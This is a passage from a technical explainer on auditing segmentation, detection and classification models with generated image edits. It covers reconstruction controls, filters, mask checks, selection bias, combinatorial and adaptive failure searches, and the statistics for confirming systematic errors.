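The dispute over "airplane" and "real airplane" concerns the label, but a bad picture can also make a sound model look faulty. Suppose a target model segments a red bus with an IoU of 0.86, and the IoU falls to 0.55 after a generator turns the bus into wood. The model may have trouble with wooden buses, but the generator may also have garbled part of the picture, moved the outline of the bus so that the old mask no longer fits, or made the bus brown as well as wooden. A tester can attribute the drop to the target model with some confidence only after ruling out these problems with the image.

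| Explanation for the drop | Check |
|---|---|
| The picture has artefacts | Regenerate the photograph without the edit, then repeat the edit with other seeds and another generator |
| The label is wrong | Outline the object again in the edited picture and compare the result with the old mask; ask people what the object is |
| A second attribute changed too | Change the second attribute by itself |
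| The target model failed | Repeat the test on new images that pass the other checks |

### Reconstruction controls

A reconstruction control, which redraws the photograph without editing it, shows how much of a drop in a model's score comes from the redrawing. In *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing*, redrawing alone lowered the average mean IoU of the 13 models by 1.24 points on Pascal-EA (from 84.43% to 83.19%) and by 0.69 points on COCO-EA (from 44.58% to 43.89%).

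The researchers call this loss negligible compared with the effect of the edits. That is fair for material edits on Pascal-EA, where regeneration accounts for only 5% of the total drop in score from the original photographs. It is less fair for colour edits, where regeneration accounts for 31% of a 3.96-point drop. A tester who compared the colour-edited images with the originals would therefore overstate the effect of colour by almost half.

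The loss also differs between models. On Pascal-EA it ranges from 0.55 points for Mask2Former to 2.63 for X-Decoder, although the X-Decoder figure may be a copying error. The table lists the same X-Decoder score, 87.21%, for reconstructed images and for weather edits, and the model's published robustness ratio is more consistent with a baseline of about 89%. The next highest loss is 1.42 points.

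A reconstruction control misses any damage that only a real edit causes. When Gen4Seg reconstructs a red bus, the caption and the copied attention maps match, because both correspond to the same photograph. When it makes the bus wooden, the new caption conflicts with the features copied from the reconstruction, and the energy function pushes the image further towards the caption. The program then joins the wooden bus to the reconstructed background, which can leave a seam that a plain reconstruction doesn't have. Generators were probably also trained on far fewer images of wooden buses than red ones, and may draw them less well. If these defects together lower IoU by five points, a tester who subtracted only the drop measured on reconstructions would wrongly attribute those five points to the wood.

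A closer control is to run the whole editing procedure with the bus's existing colour as the target. The energy function and the blending step would operate as usual, and any loss would come from the procedure. This would not test how well the generator draws wood. For that, the tester can repeat the edit with a different generator, which is unlikely to make all the same mistakes.

*EDCT-Bench* (Ding, Vasa and colleagues, 2026) tests vision-language models with edits from two image generators. It asks a model a question about a picture and has it explain its answer. A generator then changes something the explanation mentions, and the model is asked again. In one case, a model had based its answer on a racket's strings and still mentioned strings after the generator had replaced them with a solid surface. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.61 out of 1 with edits by Google's Gemini Image and 0.60 with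 edits by FLUX.2, so defects peculiar to one generator probably did not cause most of Gemini 2.5 Flash's errors. The scores changed more, to 0.53 and 0.54, when GPT-5.2 replaced Qwen3 as the language model that chose the edits and judged the answers, although the margins of error overlap.

Using several seeds for each scene, as Boreiko and colleagues did, takes less work and deals with chance defects. This does not help if the generator makes the same mistake every time, such as blurring the wheels of sports cars.

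### When the edit changes a second attribute

Gen4Seg acknowledges that changing an object's material to wood may also turn it brown, because diffusion models learn which attributes usually occur together. A mask cannot prevent this, since both changes are inside the object, and a reconstruction control cannot detect it, because the colour changes only when the material does.

The tester can separate the two attributes by making every combination of them. The IoUs in this table are invented:

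| | Red | Brown |
|---|---|---|
| Metal bus | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Wooden bus | 0.58 | 0.55 |

Here the brown colour lowers the score by two or three points and the wood lowers it by 28 or 29, so the wood is the main cause. If the brown metal bus had scored 0.57 and the red wooden one 0.84, the colour would have been the cause. The red wooden bus is hard to make because the generator tends to draw wood as brown. Asking for "a wooden bus painted red" may help, but someone has to check that the result still looks like wood.

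Judging by Gen4Seg's results, colour probably doesn't explain most of the material effect. On Pascal-EA, colour edits lowered scores by fewer than three points beyond the loss from reconstruction, compared with 23 for material edits. These results don't rule out a larger effect for brown, for instance when a brown animal stands in front of brown earth.

### Filters that compare the image with its caption

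A set of several thousand edited images is too large for every check to be manual, so Gen4Seg first applies automatic filters. One uses CLIP, which converts images and captions into lists of numbers, or vectors, so that a picture and a caption that describes it have similar vectors. Let ΔI be the vector of the edited image minus that of the original, and ΔT the vector of the new caption minus that of the old one. The directional similarity is

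ρ = (ΔI · ΔT) / (|ΔI| × |ΔT|).

This is the cosine of the angle between the two changes. It is 1 if the image changed in the same direction as the caption, 0 if the changes are unrelated, and −1 if they are opposite. In a simplified example with two numbers per vector, if ΔI is (0.3, 0.4) and ΔT is (0.5, 0), then ρ = 0.15 / (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.6.

The score ignores the size of the change. If ΔI were only (0.03, 0.04), ρ would still be 0.6, although the image had hardly changed. Gen4Seg therefore also measures how well the edited image matches the new caption, to detect failed edits, and how similar it is to the original image, to detect edits that changed too much.

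These scores are useful for finding failed edits. Using a related measure, the researchers found that only 16% of the snow scenes in Multi-weather, an older generated dataset, matched a caption describing snow better than the original caption. But CLIP summarises the whole picture in one vector, so it is poor at checking masks. If the bus becomes five pixels wider, the picture still shows a wooden bus on a road, and the score should hardly change. The score is also unlikely to fall if the edit adds a second attribute that usually accompanies the first. A brown wooden bus may even match the caption "a wooden bus" better than a red wooden bus does.

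Filtering with CLIP could also favour some of the target models, because several of the open-vocabulary models in the Gen4Seg comparison use CLIP. If the filter removes wooden buses that CLIP does not recognise, it removes images that those models would probably have done badly on, while the remaining images may be no easier for the other models. This could account for part of the open-vocabulary models' small advantage on appearance edits. Comparing their scores before and after filtering would show how much.

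The researchers also assess realism with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of two sets of images. A lower FID means the sets are more alike. FID describes a whole set, so it can't show which images to remove, and its meaning depends on the reference set. According to the paper, they compared the generated weather scenes with real street photographs taken in normal conditions. A generator that failed to add snow could score well on this comparison, so FID is useful here only alongside a check that the snow is present.

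### Comparing masks before and after

The tester can check whether the old label still fits by segmenting the object again and comparing the new mask with the old one. Boreiko and colleagues did this with their generated street scenes. They gave the original Segment Anything Model (SAM) one point at the centre of each car's old mask and computed the IoU between the mask it returned and the old one. They also compared the pixels inside the old mask before and after outpainting.

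The two comparisons detect different errors. The standard inpainting model did well on the pixel comparison, but it tended to extend the cars, which lowered the mask IoU. A tester who checked only the inside of the mask would have missed this.

SAM's own errors can also cause a low IoU. A single point on a car door could mean the door or the whole car, so SAM may return only part of the object. The tester can allow for such errors by also running SAM on the original picture. If SAM's mask has an IoU of 0.92 with the label before the edit, an IoU of 0.91 afterwards is no reason to reject the image.

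Boreiko and colleagues used the comparison only for unobstructed cars. Partly hidden cars need it more, because extending the front car even slightly covers more of the car behind it and changes both masks. They are also harder to check, because the centre of the rear car's full outline may lie on the front car. A point on the visible part of the rear car would be a better choice.

### Measuring where the picture changed

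Ding and colleagues check instead whether the changes are in the right place. Their procedure has five steps.

1. A language model reads the edit instruction and identifies the type of edit and the target object.
2. A detector finds the object and SAM 2, the successor to SAM, outlines it. They work on the original picture, unless the edit adds an object, in which case they work on the edited one.
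3. The program enlarges the mask slightly to allow for imprecise borders. The result is the target region M.
4. It aligns the edited picture with the original by matching distinctive points and then correcting small local shifts.
5. It marks a pixel as changed if its colour and local contrast differ enough, or if the pattern around it does.

The program then calculates two shares:

r_in = changed pixels inside M / all pixels inside M

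r_out = changed pixels outside M / all pixels outside M.

It accepts the edit if r_in is above 10% and r_out is below 30%. The first condition rejects edits that did almost nothing, and the second rejects those that changed too much of the background. Finding the object in the original picture is sensible, because a detector might not recognise a racket without its strings.

The limits are too lenient for testing segmentation. In a picture of 600,000 pixels with a target region of 60,000, almost 162,000 pixels outside the region could change, nearly three times the area of the object. The check also allows the errors that matter most to a segmentation score. If the bus grows by a few pixels, the enlarged mask may cover the growth, and the alignment step may partly reverse it before the comparison. This matters little when the question is what kind of racket someone is holding. Someone testing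 segmentation models could keep the general method but omit the local alignment, set a much lower limit for r_out and measure a narrow band around the original outline separately.

Ding and colleagues compared the check with two people's judgements of 128 edits. The check agreed with one person on 115 edits and with the other on 122, while the two people agreed with each other on 111. If every judgement was either "valid" or "invalid", both people must have disagreed with the check on only one edit.

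That is a good result, but most of the edits were valid. One person accepted at least 100 of them and the other at least 112, so a program that accepted everything would have agreed with the first person at least 78% of the time and with the second at least 88%. The share of invalid edits that the check caught would be more informative. The two people were also judging whether the edit showed what it was supposed to, which is less strict than requiring an unchanged outline.

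### Filtering pixels with another segmentation model

Gen4Seg's second automatic filter removes individual pixels from the evaluation instead of whole images. It uses UperNet, a segmentation network trained on real photographs, as a surrogate model to identify which pixels look wrong.

For each pixel, the surrogate gives a probability p to the class in the label. Its loss is −ln p, which is 0 when p is 1 and grows as p falls. The researchers calculate the surrogate's average loss for each class on real photographs. If l is the average for "bus", the filter removes any pixel labelled "bus" in an edited image whose loss is

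greater than 2 × l, or less than l / 2.

The idea is that an unusually high loss indicates a damaged image or a wrong label. In the researchers' examples, the filter removes object boundaries, failed edits and areas that make no sense. However, the loss is also high when the image and label are fine but the surrogate doesn't recognise the object.

Suppose l is 0.20, so the filter keeps pixels with a loss between 0.10 and 0.40. For these pixels, the surrogate gives the correct class a probability between 67% and 90%. If the surrogate chooses the wrong class for a pixel, the correct class has a probability of at most 50%, so the loss is at least 0.69. The filter therefore removes every bus pixel that the surrogate gets wrong.

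Now take a wooden bus of 1,000 pixels, with a garbled roof, and two target models:

| Part of the bus | Pixels | Surrogate's probability for "bus" | Loss | Filter | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front | 500 | 80% | 0.22 | Keeps | 500 right | 300 right |
| Wooden side | 400 | 20% | 1.61 | Removes | 0 right | 400 right |
| Garbled roof | 100 | 10% | 2.30 | Removes | 0 right | 0 right |

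A careful person would remove only the roof. If neither model marks anything outside the bus, Model A then has an IoU of 500 / 900 = 0.56 and Model B 700 / 900 = 0.78. The filter also removes the wooden side, so Model A scores 500 / 500 = 1 and Model B 300 / 500 = 0.60. The filter hides Model A's failure on wood and reverses the ranking because Model A shares the surrogate's weakness.

The lower limit causes a different problem because segmentation models are usually very confident about most pixels and badly wrong about a few. If 90% of the bus pixels have a loss of 0.01 and the other 10% have a loss of 1.91, the average is 0.20, but no pixel has a loss between 0.10 and 0.40. As written, the rule would remove the whole bus, but in practice it seems to remove much less. When the researchers discarded every image in which the flagged area exceeded 10% of the picture, they lost only 14 of 200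 from Pascal VOC. The program may apply a milder rule than the formula.

They tried three other surrogates on the same 200 images. OCRNet flagged 14, Segmenter 19 and Mask2Former 23. The remaining images matched their captions about equally well, at 87% to 90% by the CLIP measure, so the researchers conclude that the choice of surrogate makes little difference. But a caption match does not show whether the removed pixels were bad. Mask2Former may flag more because a stronger model has a lower average loss, which makes the upper limit stricter.

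Testers could check the filter directly by applying it to unedited photographs with careful human labels, where nearly everything it removed would be a false alarm. They could also use the surrogate to select areas for a person to inspect, and remove only those the person finds damaged or wrongly labelled. Material edits still lower the Pascal-EA score by 23 points after filtering, so the filter leaves many errors in place. It may have made the effect of material look smaller than it is, while labels such as "cat" for a wooden sculpture make it look larger.

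### Human review and the images it leaves out

CAFE relied much more on people. Liang and colleagues started with 48,423 edited images and kept 2,146 (4.4%). Before the two-out-of-three vote described earlier, reviewers removed images with obvious defects, then checked the quality of the remaining edits and whether both prompts were plausible.

Generator errors account for only some of the 95.6% of images that were rejected. Reviewers also rejected poorly fitting masks and implausible instructions from Gemini, and some of the rules are hard to satisfy. For instance, when the surroundings change, even the lighting and shadows on the object must stay the same. This protects the mask, but it can make a teddy bear in the snow look pasted in, because its fur is still lit as it was in the living room.

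Retention rates are hard to compare between studies because they filter images differently. Mütze and colleagues kept 99% of the street images in their first set, but they removed only those in which no new object had appeared. Ding and colleagues retried each rejected edit once, which succeeded for about a fifth of them, and excluded the rest from the score. If 30% of edits failed at first, 76% would be kept after the retry.

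Strict selection makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it can change what the test measures. Suppose a generator makes 1,000 edits, half in simple scenes and half in crowded ones. With perfect edits, a target model would fail on 10% of the simple scenes and 40% of the crowded ones, or 25% overall. Crowded scenes are harder to edit, so reviewers keep 8% of the simple images and only 0.8% of the crowded ones. That leaves 40 simple images and 4 crowded ones, which is also a retention rate of 4.4%. The expected failure rate is now

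(40 × 10% + 4 × 40%) / 44 = 12.7%,

about half the correct figure. If the reviewers had kept 4.4% of each group, the expected rate would still have been 25%. A low retention rate by itself therefore does not prove that the sample is biased. The tester needs the rate for each kind of scene.

With those rates, the tester can correct the result by giving each group its original weight. Here, counting the simple and crowded scenes equally brings the expected failure rate back to 25%. But the estimate for crowded scenes would depend on four images, and the correction assumes that those four resemble the ones the reviewers rejected. Making more crowded images until enough of them pass is safer.

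Selecting images can also make a test harder. CAFE's rules exclude mild edits by requiring surroundings that are strongly incompatible with the object and surfaces that strongly suggest something else. Its error rates therefore apply to deliberately misleading images and are not estimates of how often models would be wrong on ordinary ones.

The overall error rate also depends on the mix of edits. Liang and colleagues say that reviewers accepted a smaller share of material edits than of the other two kinds. Material edits mislead SAM 3 most often, and they make up 21% of the final samples. If each kind made up a third, SAM 3's overall rate of accepting misleading prompts would rise from 21% to 28%. The separate rates for each kind of edit do not depend on the mix.

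Better edits reduce the need for selection. Gen4Seg compared captions of about 12, 30 and 60 tokens (words or parts of words) and found that the shortest worked best. With the longest captions, the structural change in the edited images more than doubled, and their CLIP score fell from 0.51 to 0.17. The paper suggests this is mainly because the version of Stable Diffusion it used handles short prompts better, so short captions may not be best for newer generators.

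### When another detector makes the labels

When an edit invalidates the old box or mask, another model can draw the new one. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, used this method to make training data. They added camouflage to photographs of military vehicles and had the detector GroundingDINO draw the boxes. The vehicle types came from the original photographs, and the researchers checked the images by eye to correct missing and false boxes. They then trained another version of GroundingDINO on the images and tested it on real photographs of camouflaged vehicles.

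They also removed images with defects such as invented vehicles, distorted outlines, missing parts, merged objects and camouflage that could not physically stay in place. This list would also be useful to reviewers of test images. In one rejected image, the generator had removed the gun barrel. A defect like this can make the label wrong as well as the picture, because the barrel helps distinguish one type of vehicle from another.

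Labels from a detector are riskier in a test set, because the target model may share the detector's weaknesses. Suppose a set of images contains 100 camouflaged vehicles and the labelling detector finds 80. Target A, which is closely related to that detector, finds 78 of the 80 and 2 of the other 20. Target B finds 70 of the 80 and 18 of the other 20. Target B finds more of the vehicles, 88 against 80, but scores lower on the detector's labels, 70 against 78.

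| | Vehicles found | True recall | Recall according to the labels | Correct detections counted as false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target A | 80 | 80% | 98% | 2 |
| Target B | 88 | 88% | 88% | 18 |

Target B is better, but the test favours Target A. The test doesn't count a miss as an error when the labelling detector misses the same vehicle, and these shared misses may be exactly the systematic errors the tester is looking for. More images from the same process would not help, since their labels would have the same gaps.

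Stein and colleagues avoided much of this risk. Their photographs are mostly close-ups of vehicles, so a missing box is easy to notice, and the final test used real images. In a crowded street scene, a person checking suggested boxes could easily overlook the same half-hidden car that the detector missed. It is safer to keep the original label where the edit allows it, and otherwise to use a labelling model unrelated to the model being tested. An audit of SAM 3, for example, should not depend entirely on masks from SAM 2. The tester can also have people label a random sample of the images without seeing the suggested boxes, and count the objects that the labelling model missed.

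## Searching for failing combinations and confirming them

Generating and checking each usable test image takes time, so testers can test only a small share of the possible attribute combinations. Six attributes with five values each give 5⁶ = 15,625 scenes, and nine seeds per scene make 140,625 images. Realistic attribute lists are much longer. *FailureAtlas* (2025), which looks for things that image generators cannot draw, allows each object at most two attributes and still has about 7.36 million combinations. At 25 images per combination, a full search would need 184 million images.

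### Covering every pair or triple

Combinatorial testing makes sure that every combination of a few values appears in at least one test scene, without trying every possible scene. In the example, 25 well-chosen scenes contain every pair of values, such as "red" with "fog", and 125 contain every triple.

To construct the 25 scenes, number the values of each attribute from 0 to 4. For every choice of two numbers a and b in this range, give the six attributes the values

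a, b, a + b, a + 2b, a + 3b, a + 4b,

and keep only the remainder after dividing by 5. Any two of the six values determine a and b, so each pair of values occurs in exactly one scene. If the third value is 2 and the fourth is 4, for instance, then b must be 2 and a must be 0. A similar rule with three starting numbers gives the 125 scenes.

The alternative is to draw scenes at random, as BEV2EGO does. The table gives the chance that a test includes a particular pair or triple of values.

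| Scenes tested | Pair, random scenes | Pair, chosen scenes | Triple, random scenes | Triple, chosen scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 64% | 100% | 18% | 20% |
| 125 | 99% | 100% | 63% | 100% |

A pairwise test is hardly better than random sampling at finding failures that occur only when three particular values are combined. Its 25 scenes contain only 500 of the 2,500 possible triples, so it misses such a failure four times out of five.

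When a scene fails, any of its 15 pairs of values could be responsible, as could a larger combination. To find the cause, the tester has to make further images that change one value at a time.

### A failure that needs several attributes at once

*Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues, 2023) applied combinatorial testing to classifiers. It first showed why the tester has to name the attributes in the caption. Stable Diffusion generated 40,000 images from the caption "An image of a car", and CLIP sorted them into 100 combinations of colour, car type and background. An even spread would have put 1% of the images in each combination, but at least one combination made up less than 0.01%. When the captions named each combination in turn, every combination made up at least 0.5%.

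In their main experiment, Metzen and colleagues generated images of minivans with different viewpoints, sizes, colours, weather and backgrounds. These attributes allow 18,720 combinations. The researchers tested 1,230 of them, enough to include every combination of three attribute values, with 16 images each. This took about 20,000 images, compared with about 300,000 for testing every combination.

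Metzen and colleagues found one failing combination in pictures of a small orange minivan seen from behind in front of a snowy forest. ViT-B/16, a transformer, labelled 300 of 1,000 of these pictures "snowplow". The model consistently recognised the minivan when only one attribute of an ordinary minivan picture was changed, so a test of single attributes would have missed the problem. Metzen and colleagues suggest that snowplows are more often orange and more often seen in snowy forests, and that a rear view hides the absence of a plough. The generator had probably not drawn snowplows by mistake, because another classifier, ConvNeXt-B, labelled only 1% of pictures from the same caption "snowplow".

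Metzen and colleagues also tested whether their method could find a known error. They built 20 classifiers that tended to mistake cars of one chosen colour, type and background for trucks, and ranked all 100 combinations by how badly each classifier did on them. With at least 16 images per combination, the planted error ranked at or near the top. Images generated with Stable Diffusion 1.5 gave much better rankings than images from two later versions. They attribute this to version 1.5 following the captions more faithfully.

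### Letting earlier failures guide the search

Unlike a covering test, which fixes all its scenes in advance, an adaptive search uses the first failures to decide what to test next. *SeFaR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) describes an adaptive search that can also add attributes the tester did not think of.

1. The tester writes a requirement, for example that the car must not accelerate if another vehicle is less than 10 metres ahead in the same lane, and collects 100 images on which the target model meets it.
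2. The tester lists attributes that should make no difference and arranges them from general to specific, for instance from "vehicle in front" to "colour" to "green".
3. An image-editing model changes one attribute in every image ten times, which gives 1,000 edited images per attribute.
4. The program runs the target model on the edited images and keeps those that fail, together with their originals.
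5. A vision-language model compares each failing image with its original and describes what changed. It first chooses from the tester's list and then, if the tester left the list open, adds changes in its own words.
6. The program groups descriptions with similar meanings, such as "blue" and "dark blue". The largest groups become the attributes for the next round.
7. The program returns to step 3 with these narrower attributes and drops or postpones those that caused few failures. It stops at the most specific attributes or when it reaches a limit set by the tester.

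This search found failures with teal vehicles, although teal was not on the original list.

Step 6 can be misleading because it counts descriptions only among the failures. If the editing model paints half of all vehicles blue, about half of the failures will involve blue even if colour has no effect. The next round corrects for this by testing each colour separately. Blue accounted for 69% of the image pairs in the grouping step, but the target model failed on 11.3% of the images when the editor changed vehicles to blue, compared with 39.7% for green.

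These figures are for a network that predicts acceleration and steering. Mozumder and colleagues also tested a YOLOv8 detector that finds traffic cones and pedestrians for a NASA rover, and a DeepLabV3 segmentation model that marks large rocks in photographs of Mars. The detector failed more often after broad changes to the background than after most changes to a single detail. The segmentation model failed on 2.4% of images with an added dust storm, or about 24 images, and on none with strong winds or sun glare. A person could check those 24 or so images to see whether the dust had hidden the rocks.

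Mozumder and colleagues conclude that combined changes amplify a model's weaknesses. In one example, the driving network was required not to steer left from the leftmost lane. It failed this requirement on 29.1% of images after changes in lighting, 26.7% after changes to a traffic-light pole and 51.3% after both. If the two changes caused failures independently, the combined rate would be 1 − 0.709 × 0.733 = 48%, so there is little sign of amplification here. The failure rate for green trucks was 25.5%, lower than for green vehicles in general.

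An adaptive search can also drop a promising attribute too early. If it had changed the minivan's colour, size and background one at a time, it would have found no failures and dropped all three. A tester can reduce this risk by starting with scenes that cover every three-way combination of attribute values and then searching adaptively around the ones that fail.

### Searching without named attributes

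Some programs alter images directly until the target model fails. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) introduced HyNeA, which does this with gradients. HyNeA generates a picture, calculates how small adjustments to the generator would change the target model's answer, makes the adjustments that bring the answer closer to a chosen mistake, and repeats the process. A second term in the calculation keeps the picture close to the original.

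On driving scenes, HyNeA ran a YOLOv8 detector about 6 times per test image. GIFTbench, an older program that mixes and mutates the generator's starting noise, ran it about 232 times. The difference in computing time was smaller, with 113 seconds for HyNeA and 175 for GIFTbench, because HyNeA calculates gradients through a diffusion model, which is slow. HyNeA also needs access to the target model's internal calculations, which the owner of a commercial model may not provide.

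Some of the failures HyNeA finds may not be real. Human raters said the original object was still present in 79% of its edited ImageNet pictures, compared with 46% for GIFTbench. Weissl and colleagues did not have people rate the driving scenes. HyNeA also produces a collection of failing pictures without a description of what they have in common. To find a systematic error, the tester still has to describe the pictures, group them and make new ones that fit the description.

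Many failing images may also represent only a few problems. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) notes that two failing scenes may differ only in a slight rotation of a piece of luggage, so it measures the diversity of failures as well as their number.

To show that a search method is useful, researchers need to compare it with random search on the same budget. *Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (2026) does this for a detector that finds screws in laptops. Its evolutionary search keeps the most promising alterations from each round and varies them further. Both this search and the random search produce about 330,800 altered images from 827 originals.

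### Why the failure rate of a search is not the failure rate in use

HyNeA reached a 100% failure rate on the driving scenes because it kept changing each picture until the detector failed. This rate shows that the search worked, but it doesn't measure how often the detector would fail on pictures from an ordinary driver's camera.

Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) built the *ImageNet-D* test set by selecting failures. They used Stable Diffusion to generate pictures of 113 kinds of objects with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials. They then kept only the pictures that four classifiers, called surrogate models, all got wrong. After people removed invalid or poor pictures, 4,835 remained.

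One of the surrogates, a large version of CLIP, was right on 94% to 96% of the pictures before the selection. Its accuracy on the final set is zero by design. The generator and captions are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the selection.

The selected pictures are also hard for models that played no part in the selection. ResNet101, for example, scores 67.7% on ImageNet and 12.6% on ImageNet-D. The accuracy of such models fell further when Zhang and colleagues used more surrogates to select the pictures, although the decline slowed after four surrogates. This is good evidence that the same pictures are difficult for different models, but it does not show how often ResNet101 would fail on unselected pictures.

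To estimate the failure rate in use, a tester would also need to know how often each kind of scene occurs, which a set of selected failures does not show either. A rare failure may still deserve attention if its consequences are serious.

Selecting the pictures that models fail on also raises the share with wrong labels. Suppose a generator makes 10,000 pictures, of which 200 do not show the requested object and 100 show it in a way that confuses all four surrogate models. If the surrogates also fail on the 200 bad pictures, the selected set contains 300 pictures, and two thirds of them have the wrong label, compared with 2% before selection. Human checks therefore matter far more after selection.

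The scores on the final set are not all comparable. MiniGPT-4, a vision-language model, scored about 72%, but it only had to choose between the right answer and the wrong answer that CLIP ranked highest, so guessing would have given 50%. The ordinary classifiers had many more possible answers.

### Failures that appear by chance

A large search also produces false discoveries. Suppose a detector misses 10% of images at random, whatever they show, so it has no systematic errors. The tester makes nine images of each scene and calls the scene a failure if the detector misses the car in at least five. The probability of this is

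P = sum from k = 5 to 9 of C(9, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9⁹⁻ᵏ = 0.00089,

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of nine. That is only 0.09%, but over 15,625 scenes it produces about 14 apparent systematic errors. At a miss rate of 20%, the number rises to about 306.

The majority rule can also miss real problems. If the detector's true miss rate for a scene is 30%, the same as the share of orange minivans labelled "snowplow", it has only a 10% chance of failing on at least five of the nine images. Combining the results of all scenes that share the suspected attributes makes such a weakness easier to find.

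Testers can weed out false discoveries by generating new images of the suspicious scenes with new seeds. If all 14 scenes had failed by chance, the expected number failing the same test again would be 14 × 0.00089, or about 0.01. The confirmation must exclude the first nine images of each scene, because the scene was chosen based on them. Even a real weakness will usually look milder the second time, since the search favours scenes with chance failures as well as difficult ones.

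To find out whether a particular attribute is responsible, the tester compares pairs of images that differ only in that attribute. Let b be the number of pairs in which the model fails on the suspect image and succeeds on its partner, and c the number in which the reverse happens. With n pairs in total, the attribute raises the failure rate by

d = (b − c) / n.

Pairs in which the model succeeds or fails on both images do not count toward b or c. If the attribute had no effect, each of the remaining b + c pairs would be equally likely to go either way. The exact version of McNemar's test calculates the p-value, which is the probability that b + c tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as the observed pairs. With b = 13 and c = 4, the p-value is 4.9%.

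A p-value below 5% is weak evidence if the tester has made many comparisons. If 20 attributes have no effect, on average one will still pass this threshold by chance. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, so 20 comparisons require a p-value below 0.25%. The threshold becomes very strict after a large search, which is another reason to use the search only to choose a few candidates and then test those on fresh images.

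The tester should also report an interval around the effect. A usual approximation for paired images is

d ± z × √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n,

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval and 2.58 for a 99% interval. Small tests give wide intervals. *AUTHENTICATION* (2025), which uses a diffusion model to look for rare failures of driving systems, reports that 6.58% of its generated images caused detection failures. This is exactly the rate for 5 failures in 76 images, the number of adversarial images it compares with the starting picture. If that is how the figure arose, the 95% interval for a single proportion runs from about 2% to 15%.

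These calculations assume that the pairs are independent. Mozumder and colleagues made 1,000 edited images per attribute, but from only 100 originals. If three unusual originals produced all 24 dust-storm failures, the result would be much weaker evidence about Mars in general than 24 failures from 24 originals. The tester should therefore use one pair per original, or treat all the edits of an original as a single unit when calculating the interval.

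### Auditing the purple SUV

The detector FCOS labelled the purple SUV on a foggy beach "bus" in all 16 of the SCROD pictures, so this combination is suitable for confirmation. If FCOS made errors independently at its average rate of 30% on plain backgrounds, 16 errors in a row would be very unlikely, even in a search through 15,625 combinations.

But the 16 pictures are not independent, because in the scenes with realistic backgrounds, Boreiko and colleagues kept the same image of the car and changed only the seed for its surroundings. FCOS may have reacted to an odd detail in that image, such as the shape of the car's windows. Confirming the failure therefore requires new cars as well as new backgrounds.

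The tester first writes down what counts as a failure. Here, FCOS fails if it reports no "car" with both confidence and IoU of at least 0.5. The suspect combination has five attributes: purple, SUV, beach, fog and small size (the picture reduced by a factor of 4.5). The tester chooses one alternative for each attribute in advance, which makes five comparisons, so the p-value threshold is 5% / 5 = 1%.

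The tester then generates 60 new purple SUVs on foggy beaches, each with its own seeds for the car and the background. Every SUV gets five partner images, each with one attribute changed. At SCROD's speed of about 50 seconds per image, the 360 images take roughly five hours. Reviewers who have not seen the detector's outputs check all the images at their final size. If they reject any image in a set of six, the tester discards the whole set so that all remaining comparisons use the same cars.

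Suppose that 50 sets survive and that FCOS fails on 31 of the 50 suspect images. The results in this table are invented.

| Change to the suspect image | Change corrects a failure (b) | Change causes a failure (c) | Drop in failure rate, in points | 99% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purple to grey | 9 | 5 | 8 | −11 to 27 | 0.42 |
| SUV to sedan | 10 | 5 | 10 | −10 to 30 | 0.30 |
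| Beach to street | 13 | 4 | 18 | −2 to 38 | 0.049 |
| Fog to clear weather | 7 | 6 | 2 | −17 to 21 | 1.00 |
| Reduction by 4.5 to reduction by 2 | 26 | 1 | 50 | 30 to 70 | below 0.001 |

The failure is real, but its rate of 62% is well below the 100% in the original pictures. Size is the only attribute with a clear effect. The size comparison is also the best controlled, because both images come from the same generated picture and differ only in how much the tester shrank it, so differences in how the generator drew the car or the beach cannot explain the result.

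The beach's effect is significant at the usual 5% threshold but not at the corrected one. Its interval includes no effect and a drop of 38 points, so the tester should repeat the comparison with more pairs before drawing a conclusion. The striking colour in the original example may have little to do with the failure, although an effect of up to 27 points is still possible.

These comparisons show that enlarging the car usually corrects the failure, but not that small size is enough to cause it, since all the small cars in the test still had at least four of the five suspect attributes. To find out, the tester can start from an ordinary scene, such as a grey sedan on a clear street, and compare the same two sizes. If FCOS fails on most of the small sedans too, the problem is small cars in general. If it recognises nearly all of them, small size causes failures only together with some of the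 other attributes, and the next test should vary those attributes two at a time.

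## Whether failures on synthetic images occur in real photographs

The last step of an audit is to look for the failure in real photographs, because it may come from how the synthetic images were made. For example, even if FCOS failed on 62% of newly generated images of purple SUVs on foggy beaches, the same chain of generators made all of those images, so the cause may be something the chain does to small cars.

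Researchers often say that a finding "transfers" to real images. This can mean four different things, which need different evidence.

| Claim | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The images look real | People mistake the generated beaches for photographs | Ratings by people, or a statistical comparison with real photographs |
| Models rank in the same order | A detector that beats FCOS on generated cars also beats it on real ones | Scores for many models on both kinds of image |
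| An attribute has the same effect | Shrinking the car raises the miss rate by 50 points on both kinds of image | Real pairs that differ only in that attribute, and the size of the effect in each set |
| A particular failure recurs | FCOS also misses small purple SUVs on real foggy beaches | Real photographs of that combination, and similar ones for comparison |

Synthetic images can rank models correctly but misrepresent how they fail on real photographs. Someone choosing between models mainly needs the ranking, but a developer who wants to fix a failure needs to know that it also occurs in real photographs. In SHIFT, for example, models ranked much the same in simulated weather as in real weather, but the simulation greatly exaggerated a standard model's calibration error in rain.

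### Hiding one photographed car behind another

A direct test of whether a failure recurs requires real photographs of the same scene, labelled with the position, orientation, colour and type of every car. Boreiko and colleagues knew of no such dataset, which was their main reason for building BEV2EGO. They therefore tested only one attribute, occlusion.

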